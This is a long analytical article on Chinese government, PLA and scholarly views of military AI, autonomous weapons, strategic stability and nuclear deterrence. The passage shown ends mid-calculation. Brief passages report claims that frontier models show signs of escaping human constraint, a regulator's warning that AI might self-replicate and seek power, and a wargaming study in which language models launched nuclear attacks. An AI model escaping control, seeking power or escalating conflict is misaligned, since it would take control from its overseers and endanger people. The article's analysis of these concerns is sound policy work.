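# Chinese official and scholarly views on AI, strategic stability and US hegemony

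## The Chinese government's position on AI and security

Chinese officials, military officers and scholars discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military power, a danger to the balance between nuclear-armed states, and an instrument of American dominance. In papers and speeches since 2021, the government has asked the great powers not to seek overwhelming military superiority through AI, said that people must keep control of weapons, and objected to barriers that keep other countries from the technology. Officials aim these appeals mostly at the United States, though they seldom name it.

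Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or escalate during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to build more or better weapons in peacetime (arms race stability). Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A government that trusts its weapons to survive can wait in a crisis and has less need to build more of them. AI could weaken that trust if better sensors and faster analysis helped an attacker find missile launchers or submarines. It could also shorten the time that commanders have to think. Many Chinese writers use "strategic stability" more broadly, for the whole political relationship between great powers, so a Chinese diplomat and an American arms controller may mean different things by the phrase.

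China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its deterrent under that policy rests entirely on a second strike, and for decades it kept only a small force. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026) disputes the conclusion of many in Washington that China has dropped minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate, and is moving rapidly toward parity. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' judgment of who the main adversary is, and that this adversary has changed from the Soviet Union to the United States.

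### How much authority a Chinese text carries

Speeches by Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of the Communist Party, rank highest, as their treatment in state media shows. In September 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed a speech by Xi on basic research. Cowhig (2026), in *2026 April/September*, recorded that the speech led the national evening news and that an interpretive article then ran on the front page of *People's Daily*.

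Papers that the Foreign Ministry issues or submits to the United Nations come next. They state settled policy in wording that diplomats will have to defend for years, so they are reliable but rather uninformative.

It is harder to tell whose views a *Qiushi* essay represents when it is not by a leader. Tsai and Kao, in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, describe a network of writing teams inside the Party that publish under invented personal names. Outsiders take such a name for a journalist's, but Party members recognise the unit behind it. China Media Project (2010) reported on one such name, "Zheng Qingyuan", which appeared on a series of major editorials in *People's Daily*.

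Newspapers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, rank lower on questions of national policy because they often publish officers' arguments about what doctrine should be. Individual scholars speak for themselves, though some advise the government. This ranking is a rough guide to authority but a poor guide to candour, since a scholar can write plainly about things a ministry will only allude to.

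### The official papers from 2021 to 2025

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li called it China's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the treaty. The paper remains China's fullest official statement on AI and war.

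In its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs first asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The ministry links the pursuit of such an advantage to deeper strategic miscalculation, lost trust, escalating conflicts and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". It also says that no one may use military AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony". In Chinese usage, hegemony (*baquan*) means a great power's domination of other states, and Chinese officials normally apply the word to the United States.

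The ministry's requests come with important qualifications. It does not define "absolute" advantage, which leaves every country free to seek ordinary advantage, and it expressly allows countries to go on "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence. It says that weapon systems must be under human control, but asks only for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls for self-restraint in research and for a human to bear final responsibility. In the last paragraph, the ministry turns to trade. It opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and calls for the removal of man-made barriers in science and technology. Later papers also combine arguments about weapons with arguments about access to technology.

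Chinese officials sometimes speak more sharply than they write. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing others' progress in pursuit of "technological hegemony" (Zhang 2023, *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council Briefing*). He also asked states to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that people can always press a stop button. This request went well beyond what China had told the CCW a year earlier.

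Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the initiative covers development, security and governance. The full text, published as the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is mainly about civilian AI. It proposes testing systems according to their level of risk, protecting personal data, sharing AI under open-source terms, giving developing countries a larger voice, and discussing a new international institution within the UN.

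The Global AI Governance Initiative has only one sentence on armed forces, which asks major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude". Its demand for human control appears in a clause about companies and laboratories. It is much more specific about barriers to AI development. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep others from developing AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese scholars treat those controls as part of a wider policy of containment.

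In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which encouraged states to address the subject, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). China responded in April 2025 with the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The ministry repeated its warnings against seeking absolute advantage and using AI to serve hegemony, and added that states should not undermine "the legitimate security interests of others". It still called for human control and final human responsibility. However, the submission leaves out two items from 2021, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time and self-restraint in research, and the ministry instead asks that precautions not hinder innovation. This wording is looser than in 2021, but the ministry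 gave no reason for the difference and a short submission may simply omit things, so it would be rash to call this a change of policy.

None of these papers mentions nuclear weapons. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), the Chinese government's general statement of its security diplomacy, lists twenty priorities. The third is the principle that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and the fifteenth is AI, but the paper does not link them. China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in a 2024 statement with President Biden, but has not done so in its own policy papers.

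### Xi's Shanghai speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization that might be based in the city, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). The Global AI Governance Action Plan is dated the same day, 26 July 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of its AI papers. The plan deals mostly with infrastructure, data, standards and training, and adds little on war.

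A year later Xi attended the conference in person and announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been established. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South" (developing countries). He promised these countries 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

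Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it there. He also said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Near the end of the speech, he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not mention armed forces or weapons.

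The phrase about loss of control drew more attention from specialists than anything else in the speech. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum convened by Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of the risk in relation to AI specifically. Arcesati added that "controllable" has long been an elastic word in Chinese policy, which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati was not persuaded that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about systems with goals of their own. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave more weight to the passage's position in the speech, noting that leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks, while Xi made it the second of four points.

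### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

Four months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan 2026), which used language about catastrophe that Xi had avoided. The byline looks like a pen name. It shares two characters with the "Zheng Qingyuan" of 2010, but this does not establish a common author.

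Qing Yuan first discusses the difficulty of governing a technology that keeps changing, then the risks that cross borders. The military passage is a single sentence. It argues that states are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster and intelligent command systems are shortening the time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgment can very easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also argues that international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and leaves unclear who is responsible for war crimes. This is an argument about crisis stability, though Qing Yuan does not use the term or mention nuclear forces.

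The next sentence is the one that foreign readers noticed. Qing Yuan writes that, more alarming still, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might lead to risks that threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan then gives several reasons why governments have done so little. Negotiations are slow, the many forums are badly connected, and shared principles do not turn into rules. Qing Yuan also blames geopolitics, saying that "individual countries" have treated AI as a security matter and a tool, imposed repeated rounds of export controls, and bypassed the UN to form club-like circles. As a result, on this account, trust between the major powers keeps falling and cooperation stalls in several fields, including the control of military AI.

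Qing Yuan argues that, since agreement on every issue is out of reach for now, states should begin with less sensitive areas, namely climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday services, and build trust through projects that show results. For autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan proposes long-term dialogue. But if algorithms can push a conflict out of control and models are already escaping their constraints, this sequence leaves the most urgent dangers until last. A defender could answer that talks on sensitive subjects fail without trust and that cooperation on weather forecasts is an easy way to build it, but the essay does not explain how one would lead to the other. It also does not call for any change in China's own military programmes.

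Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays his judgment but cautions that the essay may be read as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, that it contains no call to slow down, and that some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

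China's internet regulator had already raised the idea in a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces that language through a more strongly worded edition in 2025 and a later expert commentary on the regulator's website that referred to threats to human survival. Its appearance in *Qiushi* brought the idea from technical documents into the Party's main theoretical journal. Xi's own wording is still milder, and Qing Yuan cites Xi's speech as the guide to policy.

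### Autonomous weapons and the record at conferences

China's position on autonomous weapons is the best place to see what "human control" means in practice. In the Chinese government's *Working Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group, the authors divide such weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which states should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

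- it carries enough lethal payload to kill;
- it acts without human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no one can terminate its operation once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

In a 2018 paper to the same body, China had used the same five traits to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. The list is open-ended in form, but the ban China suggested in 2022 is for weapons with all five. Such a ban would hardly constrain a military power, because few armed forces would want a machine that they cannot stop, that attacks indiscriminately and that develops beyond its design.

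The class of acceptable weapons is correspondingly wide. These weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets could qualify if an operator can call it off, even if no human approves each attack. Some weapons fit neither class, such as a munition that no one can recall after launch but that does not learn. The paper leaves their status open, and it leaves the regulation of acceptable weapons to each government.

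The definition also covers only platforms with a lethal payload. It excludes the command systems that worry Qing Yuan, which shorten decision time but don't fire weapons, and it would also exclude software that advises a nuclear commander.

China has become less supportive of the summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began outside the UN. It endorsed the short Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, which included human control over nuclear use. Xi accepted that principle in a statement with Biden two months later, so objection to it cannot be the whole explanation for China's decision in Seoul. China may also dislike forums it regards as Western-led, which would fit its steady preference for the UN, but this is an inference. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China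 nor the United States joined the final declaration.

In November 2026 the CCW's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of no fixed legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, lists China with the European and NATO states and Iran as expressing "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This counts in China's favour, since the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules at all. But the evidence is weak, because it is one line in a newspaper story and a state risks little by expressing willingness when another party is certain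 to object. A protocol on the 2022 definition would also be much narrower than the treaty most states wanted.

Beijing opposes technological barriers, but it may restrict foreign access to its own AI. Ten days before Xi praised openness in Shanghai, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If regulators impose these limits, China will be restricting AI on grounds much like those it condemns.

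### A bid for influence or a statement of fear

Many observers see the whole programme as part of a competition for influence in the developing world. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described the Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, saw WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw poorer countries onto Chinese AI systems. Schaefer thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina said that lines about respecting every civilisation are not aimed at Washington, and that China's claim to be a developing country is becoming less convincing as its economic power grows.

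The texts support this reading. Their numerical promises concern training, weather systems and access, while their military passages appeal to others. Officials also criticize safety arguments when they come from American companies. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when the heads of US laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw them as an attempt to hold China back.

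China's rules for its own companies suggest that the government cares about more than its image. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The government's security concerns include American capability as much as loss of control over AI. The same Straits Times report also describes an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

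Lu's explanation allows for both motives. The dangers of the most capable AI systems looked distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China has more to fear from such systems and more to gain by sounding responsible. The case for sincerity is stronger for civilian AI, because China has rules for it. Those rules apply to commercial developers and not the PLA, and the only weapon that China's official papers propose to ban is one with all five traits, which an army would have little reason to build.

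## How the Chinese military expects AI to change war

PLA writers say less about restraint than China's diplomats do, and mostly discuss how AI could help China win a war. They describe modern war as developing in three stages. In the first, mechanization, an army acquires modern weapons in large numbers. In the second, informatization, it uses information technology to collect data from those weapons and connect them. In the third, intelligentization (*zhinenghua*), AI manages the data, speeds up decisions and automates part of the fighting. The PLA calls war in this last stage "intelligentized warfare".

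Each stage depends on the one before it, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. Once an army has enough modern weapons producing data, it needs AI to handle the volume. The stages also overlap, and in its 2021 five-year plan China told the PLA to pursue all three together.

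The third stage entered official texts within a few years. Xi called for faster military intelligentization in his report to the 2017 Party congress, according to Bresnick (2024), *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*. Takagi (2025), *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, says that the 2017 congress did not mention the idea, but Bresnick cites the text of Xi's speech. The 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook of the PLA's National Defense University, also discussed the subject. Takagi counts three uses of the word intelligentization in Xi's report to the 2022 congress. In 2022 Xi also asked the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The newspaper *People's Navy* then explained the concept to naval personnel in a series that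 included Zhang Long (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*.

Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that its definitions were deliberately vague. Most of the detail available to outsiders therefore comes from journals and newspapers.

### From sensor to strike

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty dealt with military decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons and ten with situational awareness (knowing where everyone is and what they are doing). Another 14 covered "cognitive domain operations", in which an army uses tailored disinformation and deepfakes to change what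 an enemy population believes and feels.

Much of this writing concerns the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues found one or two articles a month in *PLA Daily* on how AI could strengthen it. AI's main attraction is speed. If one side can observe, decide and strike before the other understands what is happening, the slower side is always responding to an outdated situation. Major General Zeng Haiqing, whom Wang and colleagues cite, wrote of "instant kills". The idea also fits an older Chinese view of war as a confrontation between whole systems of weapons, which Stokes (2024) described to a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. In this view, an army wins by breaking the enemy's system apart, so it must find and hit the important links quickly.

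Chinese authors usually describe the steps separately, but an attack on an enemy warship would bring them together.

1. **Sensing.** Satellites, drones, radars and undersea sensors send in far more data than a staff could read. Software combines the reports and identifies the ship. The authors are content to leave this work to machines, though some warn that sensors have trouble telling military from civilian ships in crowded waters.
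2. **Deciding.** Software estimates the chance of success of each course of action and suggests changes to the risky ones. The commander chooses. Most authors keep a human here, at least for now.
3. **Striking.** A group of unmanned craft heads for the ship. Each has little combat power, but they share data and organise themselves like a flock of birds, with no person steering them individually. Enemy jamming may cut the link to their operators, and some authors want more autonomy for exactly this reason.
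4. **Assessing.** Sensors report the damage, software updates the picture and recommends how to redeploy the units, and the loop begins again.

Human authority is therefore strongest at the second step and weakest at the third, where the weapons are used. Some *PLA Daily* writers want a human in the loop to prevent indiscriminate killing. That requirement is stricter than China's diplomatic position, under which a highly autonomous weapon is acceptable if people can suspend it.

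Other writers in the same newspaper expect machines to take over the second step too. Takagi describes their forecast in three phases. At first, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on the history of war answers a commander's questions about similar battles. Later, it uses the commander's guidance to draft reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operations. In the last phase, AI runs everything from planning to combat, and perhaps only another AI can defeat it.

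The arguments for the last phase are not very good. One is that AI already outscores most people in law and biology exams, and so may surpass most commanders. But examiners, unlike enemies, do not hide the question or try to deceive the candidate. Another is that AI could learn to predict wars without human experience of them, because AlphaZero mastered the board game Go without studying human games. But AlphaZero had fixed rules and could play millions of perfect practice games, and a general has neither advantage. Some writers in *PLA Daily* are sceptical too. One argued that only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep up with a real battlefield, and others held that people will remain the decisive factor in war.

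### Overtaking on the curve

Chinese officers have reason to hope that AI will change war a great deal, since that could help China overtake a stronger rival. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve" (*wandao chaoche*). The phrase comes from motor racing, where a slower car that cannot pass a faster one on a straight road may do so on a bend because the leader has to brake.

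The United States has spent decades building aircraft carriers and submarines and learning to use them together, and China would need a long time to catch up in the same way. If AI changes what wins battles, part of the American investment loses its value and the gap between the two militaries narrows. In Takagi's sample, for example, advocates of deep-sea drones imagine attacking surface ships from below, so that a weaker navy could challenge a stronger one without first building an equal fleet. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology whom Wang and colleagues quote, goes further and hopes to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

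Articles in *PLA Daily* support this hope with the saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One author answered doubts about today's AI by recalling that early twentieth-century London could not get rid of the manure from its 300,000 horses until the car made the problem irrelevant. The author argued that many problems of conventional warfare may disappear in the same way. New technology can remove old problems, but the London example is no evidence that AI will. Takagi's counterexample is Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who expected bombers to win wars by terrorising civilians. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns.

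The metaphor also leaves out the possibility that the leading driver takes the bend faster. Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military intelligence technology was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers somewhat exaggerated. They were writing between 2020 and 2022, and Chinese civilian AI has since moved closer to the frontier, but an army also needs data, networks and training to use a good commercial model in battle.

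### War and artificial general intelligence

The most ambitious discussion is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. In it, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human intelligence. Both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

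Rong and Hu think AI does more than improve existing weapons. They expect that AGI would speed up scientific progress itself and give autonomous weapons an advantage in attack that defenders could hardly counter. They also consider whether AGI might abolish war, since better prediction should make wars rarer if they begin because governments misjudge each other's strength. They answer that not all wars start this way, that AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, and that good intelligence can make leaders overconfident. Striking first also becomes the best defence where attack has the advantage.

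Rong and Hu argue that AGI creates a dilemma for deterrence. A state that does not let AGI use its weapons loses much of the speed that would frighten an enemy, but a state that does entrusts human lives to a machine with no stake in them. Rong and Hu do not resolve this dilemma. They mention a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and they ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and "aligned" to human values, yet they also tell readers to embrace AGI "boldly" and to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with it.

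The article shows that senior military academics had thought about loss of control well before *Qiushi* raised it in November 2026, but it is not evidence that the PLA has a programme to build AGI. The article's English translator wrote on LessWrong that they had found no visible follow-up, and that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

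### Chen Yixin and the lesson of Iran

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. In the opening, which the Chinese news outlet Caixin printed, Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. He lists six dangers, including political disinformation and espionage. The sixth is a fundamental change in the form of military struggle. Chen writes that whoever can use algorithms to sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely can hold the initiative on the battlefield.

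Chen's example is the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, in which he argues that AI combined intelligence, assisted decisions, recognised targets, supported combat and shaped perceptions. He concludes that AI is moving from a "supporting" part on the battlefield to a "key role". In April, according to Trivium China (2026), he had cited almost the same uses in that war as proof of AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare. China Daily's English-language account for foreign readers, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), was milder. It kept the point about algorithms and strikes but left out Iran and the "key role".

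Chen runs a civilian intelligence service and does not write doctrine for the PLA. He offers no evidence that AI decided any particular engagement, and in most of the functions he names, AI assists people. His statement matters more as a sign of what the leadership is hearing. The five functions closely match earlier predictions in *PLA Daily*, and the Americans appeared to have put them into practice first. That strengthens the case for urgency but weakens the hope that China will overtake the United States during the shift to AI.

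The Defence Ministry drew a different lesson from the same war. In March 2026 its spokesman Jiang Bin, asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, criticised letting AI have too much influence over decisions on war and giving algorithms power over life and death. A government can condemn a rival's methods and still study them, but the ministry did not say what limits the PLA itself would follow.

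### Doubts inside the literature

Chinese specialists write frankly about what could go wrong with military AI. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors linked to the PLA wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

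Chinese military writers worried a great deal about the lack of good training data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train systems on, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Even records of a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy tries to deceive sensors. Some authors propose using simulated data or algorithms that learn from small samples, but simulated data, like data from exercises, may not resemble the next war.

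These writers also doubted the AI systems themselves. They wrote that machine-learning software cannot explain its advice, that an enemy can fool it with altered inputs or contaminated training data, and that no test can cover every situation in war. Several feared that people might lose control of it. Others pointed to fragile communications, weak sensors and the lack of common standards, without which different services cannot connect their equipment. These last problems are especially serious because the plan depends on linking everything together.

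Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, which is reasonable because Chinese authors may face consequences for criticising the PLA openly. The method may overstate their pessimism a little, since an engineer can ask for better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad. Bresnick also left out the personnel problems that the articles raise. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, fill part of this gap. The writers they reviewed complained that military decision-makers understand too little about AI, and warned of "information cocoons", which can mislead commanders.

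The surveys disagree about how much Chinese military writers worry about escalation and loss of control. Bresnick and Takagi found these concerns often, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to either. Their samples probably explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favors people who study those subjects, and many of his authors were outside the PLA. Wang and colleagues used PLA-affiliated journals and looked mainly at kill chains and logistics, and officers writing about how to speed up a strike have little reason to discuss whether it is wise. Rong and Hu, who published within the RAND study's period, did raise such concerns.

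### Replacing officers or assisting them

Western analysts disagree about what the PLA wants AI to do in its command posts. Some think the Party distrusts its officers and wants software to decide for them. The PLA's criticism of its own commanders gives this view some support. It uses the slogan "five incapables" to criticize officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may use advanced AI to address such failings, and say this use should be watched closely.

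Many of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied do not trust AI enough to depend on it, and some think soldiers will refuse to use systems they cannot understand. Bresnick contrasted these misgivings with American accounts of China's views, citing the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI. Takagi's sources also expect a limited role for current AI, which would help officers draft, simulate and improve plans. They expect AI to run the battle only in the predicted third phase.

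China's political system could either hinder or encourage the PLA's use of AI in command. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to benefit from software that advises commanders, presumably because advice is of little use to an officer who is not allowed to act on it. But centralisation might also make software attractive to top generals, who could use it to replace some of the decisions of junior officers and tighten their own control over distant units. The published articles favour assisting commanders as the near-term aim, but they are weak evidence about the PLA's actual plans, because many of their authors have no access to secret programmes and those who do are unlikely to write about them.

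### What the PLA has fielded

At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, examines the work behind this display, using thousands of the PLA's public procurement requests. Unlike theoretical articles, these requests show what people in the PLA intended to spend money on. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the requests cover drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions autonomously, and the essay concludes that the PLA is testing AI in many of these areas.

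The PLA is also using language models for intelligence work, or is close to doing so. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and the defence industry are probably prioritising models adapted for intelligence tasks, because general-purpose models perform poorly at them.

A request for a system does not prove that a supplier delivered it, and a vehicle shown on parade may rely on a human operator or run software that fails under jamming. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The PLA may not know how well its systems would work either, since it has never used them in a war.

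## Chinese scholars on nuclear deterrence, arms races and US containment

While officers writing in *PLA Daily* mostly ask how AI could help win battles, China's nuclear specialists ask whether the country could still retaliate if AI helped the United States strike first. Some scholars also see American military AI and restrictions on chip sales to China as parts of one effort to preserve American dominance. Chinese scholars disagree about what strategic stability means, and therefore about how these concerns are related.

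### Two schools of strategic stability

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin describes two Chinese schools of thought on strategic stability. Scholars in the first, such as Men Honghua of Tongji University, take the term to mean the overall steadiness of relations between countries. They regard nuclear weapons as one factor among many, so they see little point in discussing them alone. This view is widely influential among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. Li and military scholars such as Lu Yin belong to the second school, which uses the narrower definition from nuclear theory. That definition covers only the incentives to launch a nuclear attack or enter an arms race. Members of this school often take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners, but they have less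 academic influence in China.

China's leaders use "strategic stability" in its broad sense. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who used to work in Beijing, explains their view in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024). He writes that they think a stable relationship means first of all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with China and respects what China calls its core interests. Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing acts out of an instinctive fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. US promises about missiles would do little to reduce that fear.

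During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi promoted "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Garcia (2026) reported in *Lost in Translation* that Xi presented strategic stability as a framework for the next three years. Each side could interpret the phrase in its own way.

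The choice of meaning affects what the two governments discuss first. Chinese officials want to stabilise the political relationship before turning to nuclear issues, whereas someone who uses the narrow meaning could start with missile defence or AI in command systems. The choice also affects what counts as a threat. American chip controls don't directly endanger Chinese missiles, so they matter little under the narrow meaning, but they are an obvious source of instability under the broad one.

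### AI and the survival of China's missiles

For years China protected its very small nuclear force partly by keeping its size secret, which Li calls "quantitative ambiguity". An attacker who does not know how many missiles exist cannot be confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, so China developed missiles that move by road or submarine. The United States has since strengthened its tracking of Chinese submarines and, according to Li, is trying to develop satellites that can monitor mobile launchers on land.

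Missile defence worries Chinese specialists most because a small number of interceptors, though unable to stop a full Chinese attack, might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. The United States used to say that its homeland defences were not directed at China. Guo Xiaobing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argues that this changed with Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Trump announced in January 2025. Guo considers it the first such system that the United States has openly aimed at rivals of comparable strength.

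AI could make tracking and attack more effective. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed Chinese writing for Jamestown, an American research foundation, and found experts who expect AI to detect targets, sort sensor data and speed up decisions. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and give an attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Other authors worry about underwater drones that wait at narrow passages and follow submarines. China has only six ballistic-missile submarines, compared with America's 14, and one Chinese expert considers them inferior to those of other nuclear powers.

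An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows why detection matters so much. Let *N* be the number of Chinese launchers, each with one warhead. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker finds a launcher, *k* the chance of destroying it once found, and *m* the share of the surviving warheads that missile defences intercept. Then:

**Warheads arriving = N(1 − dk)(1 − m)**

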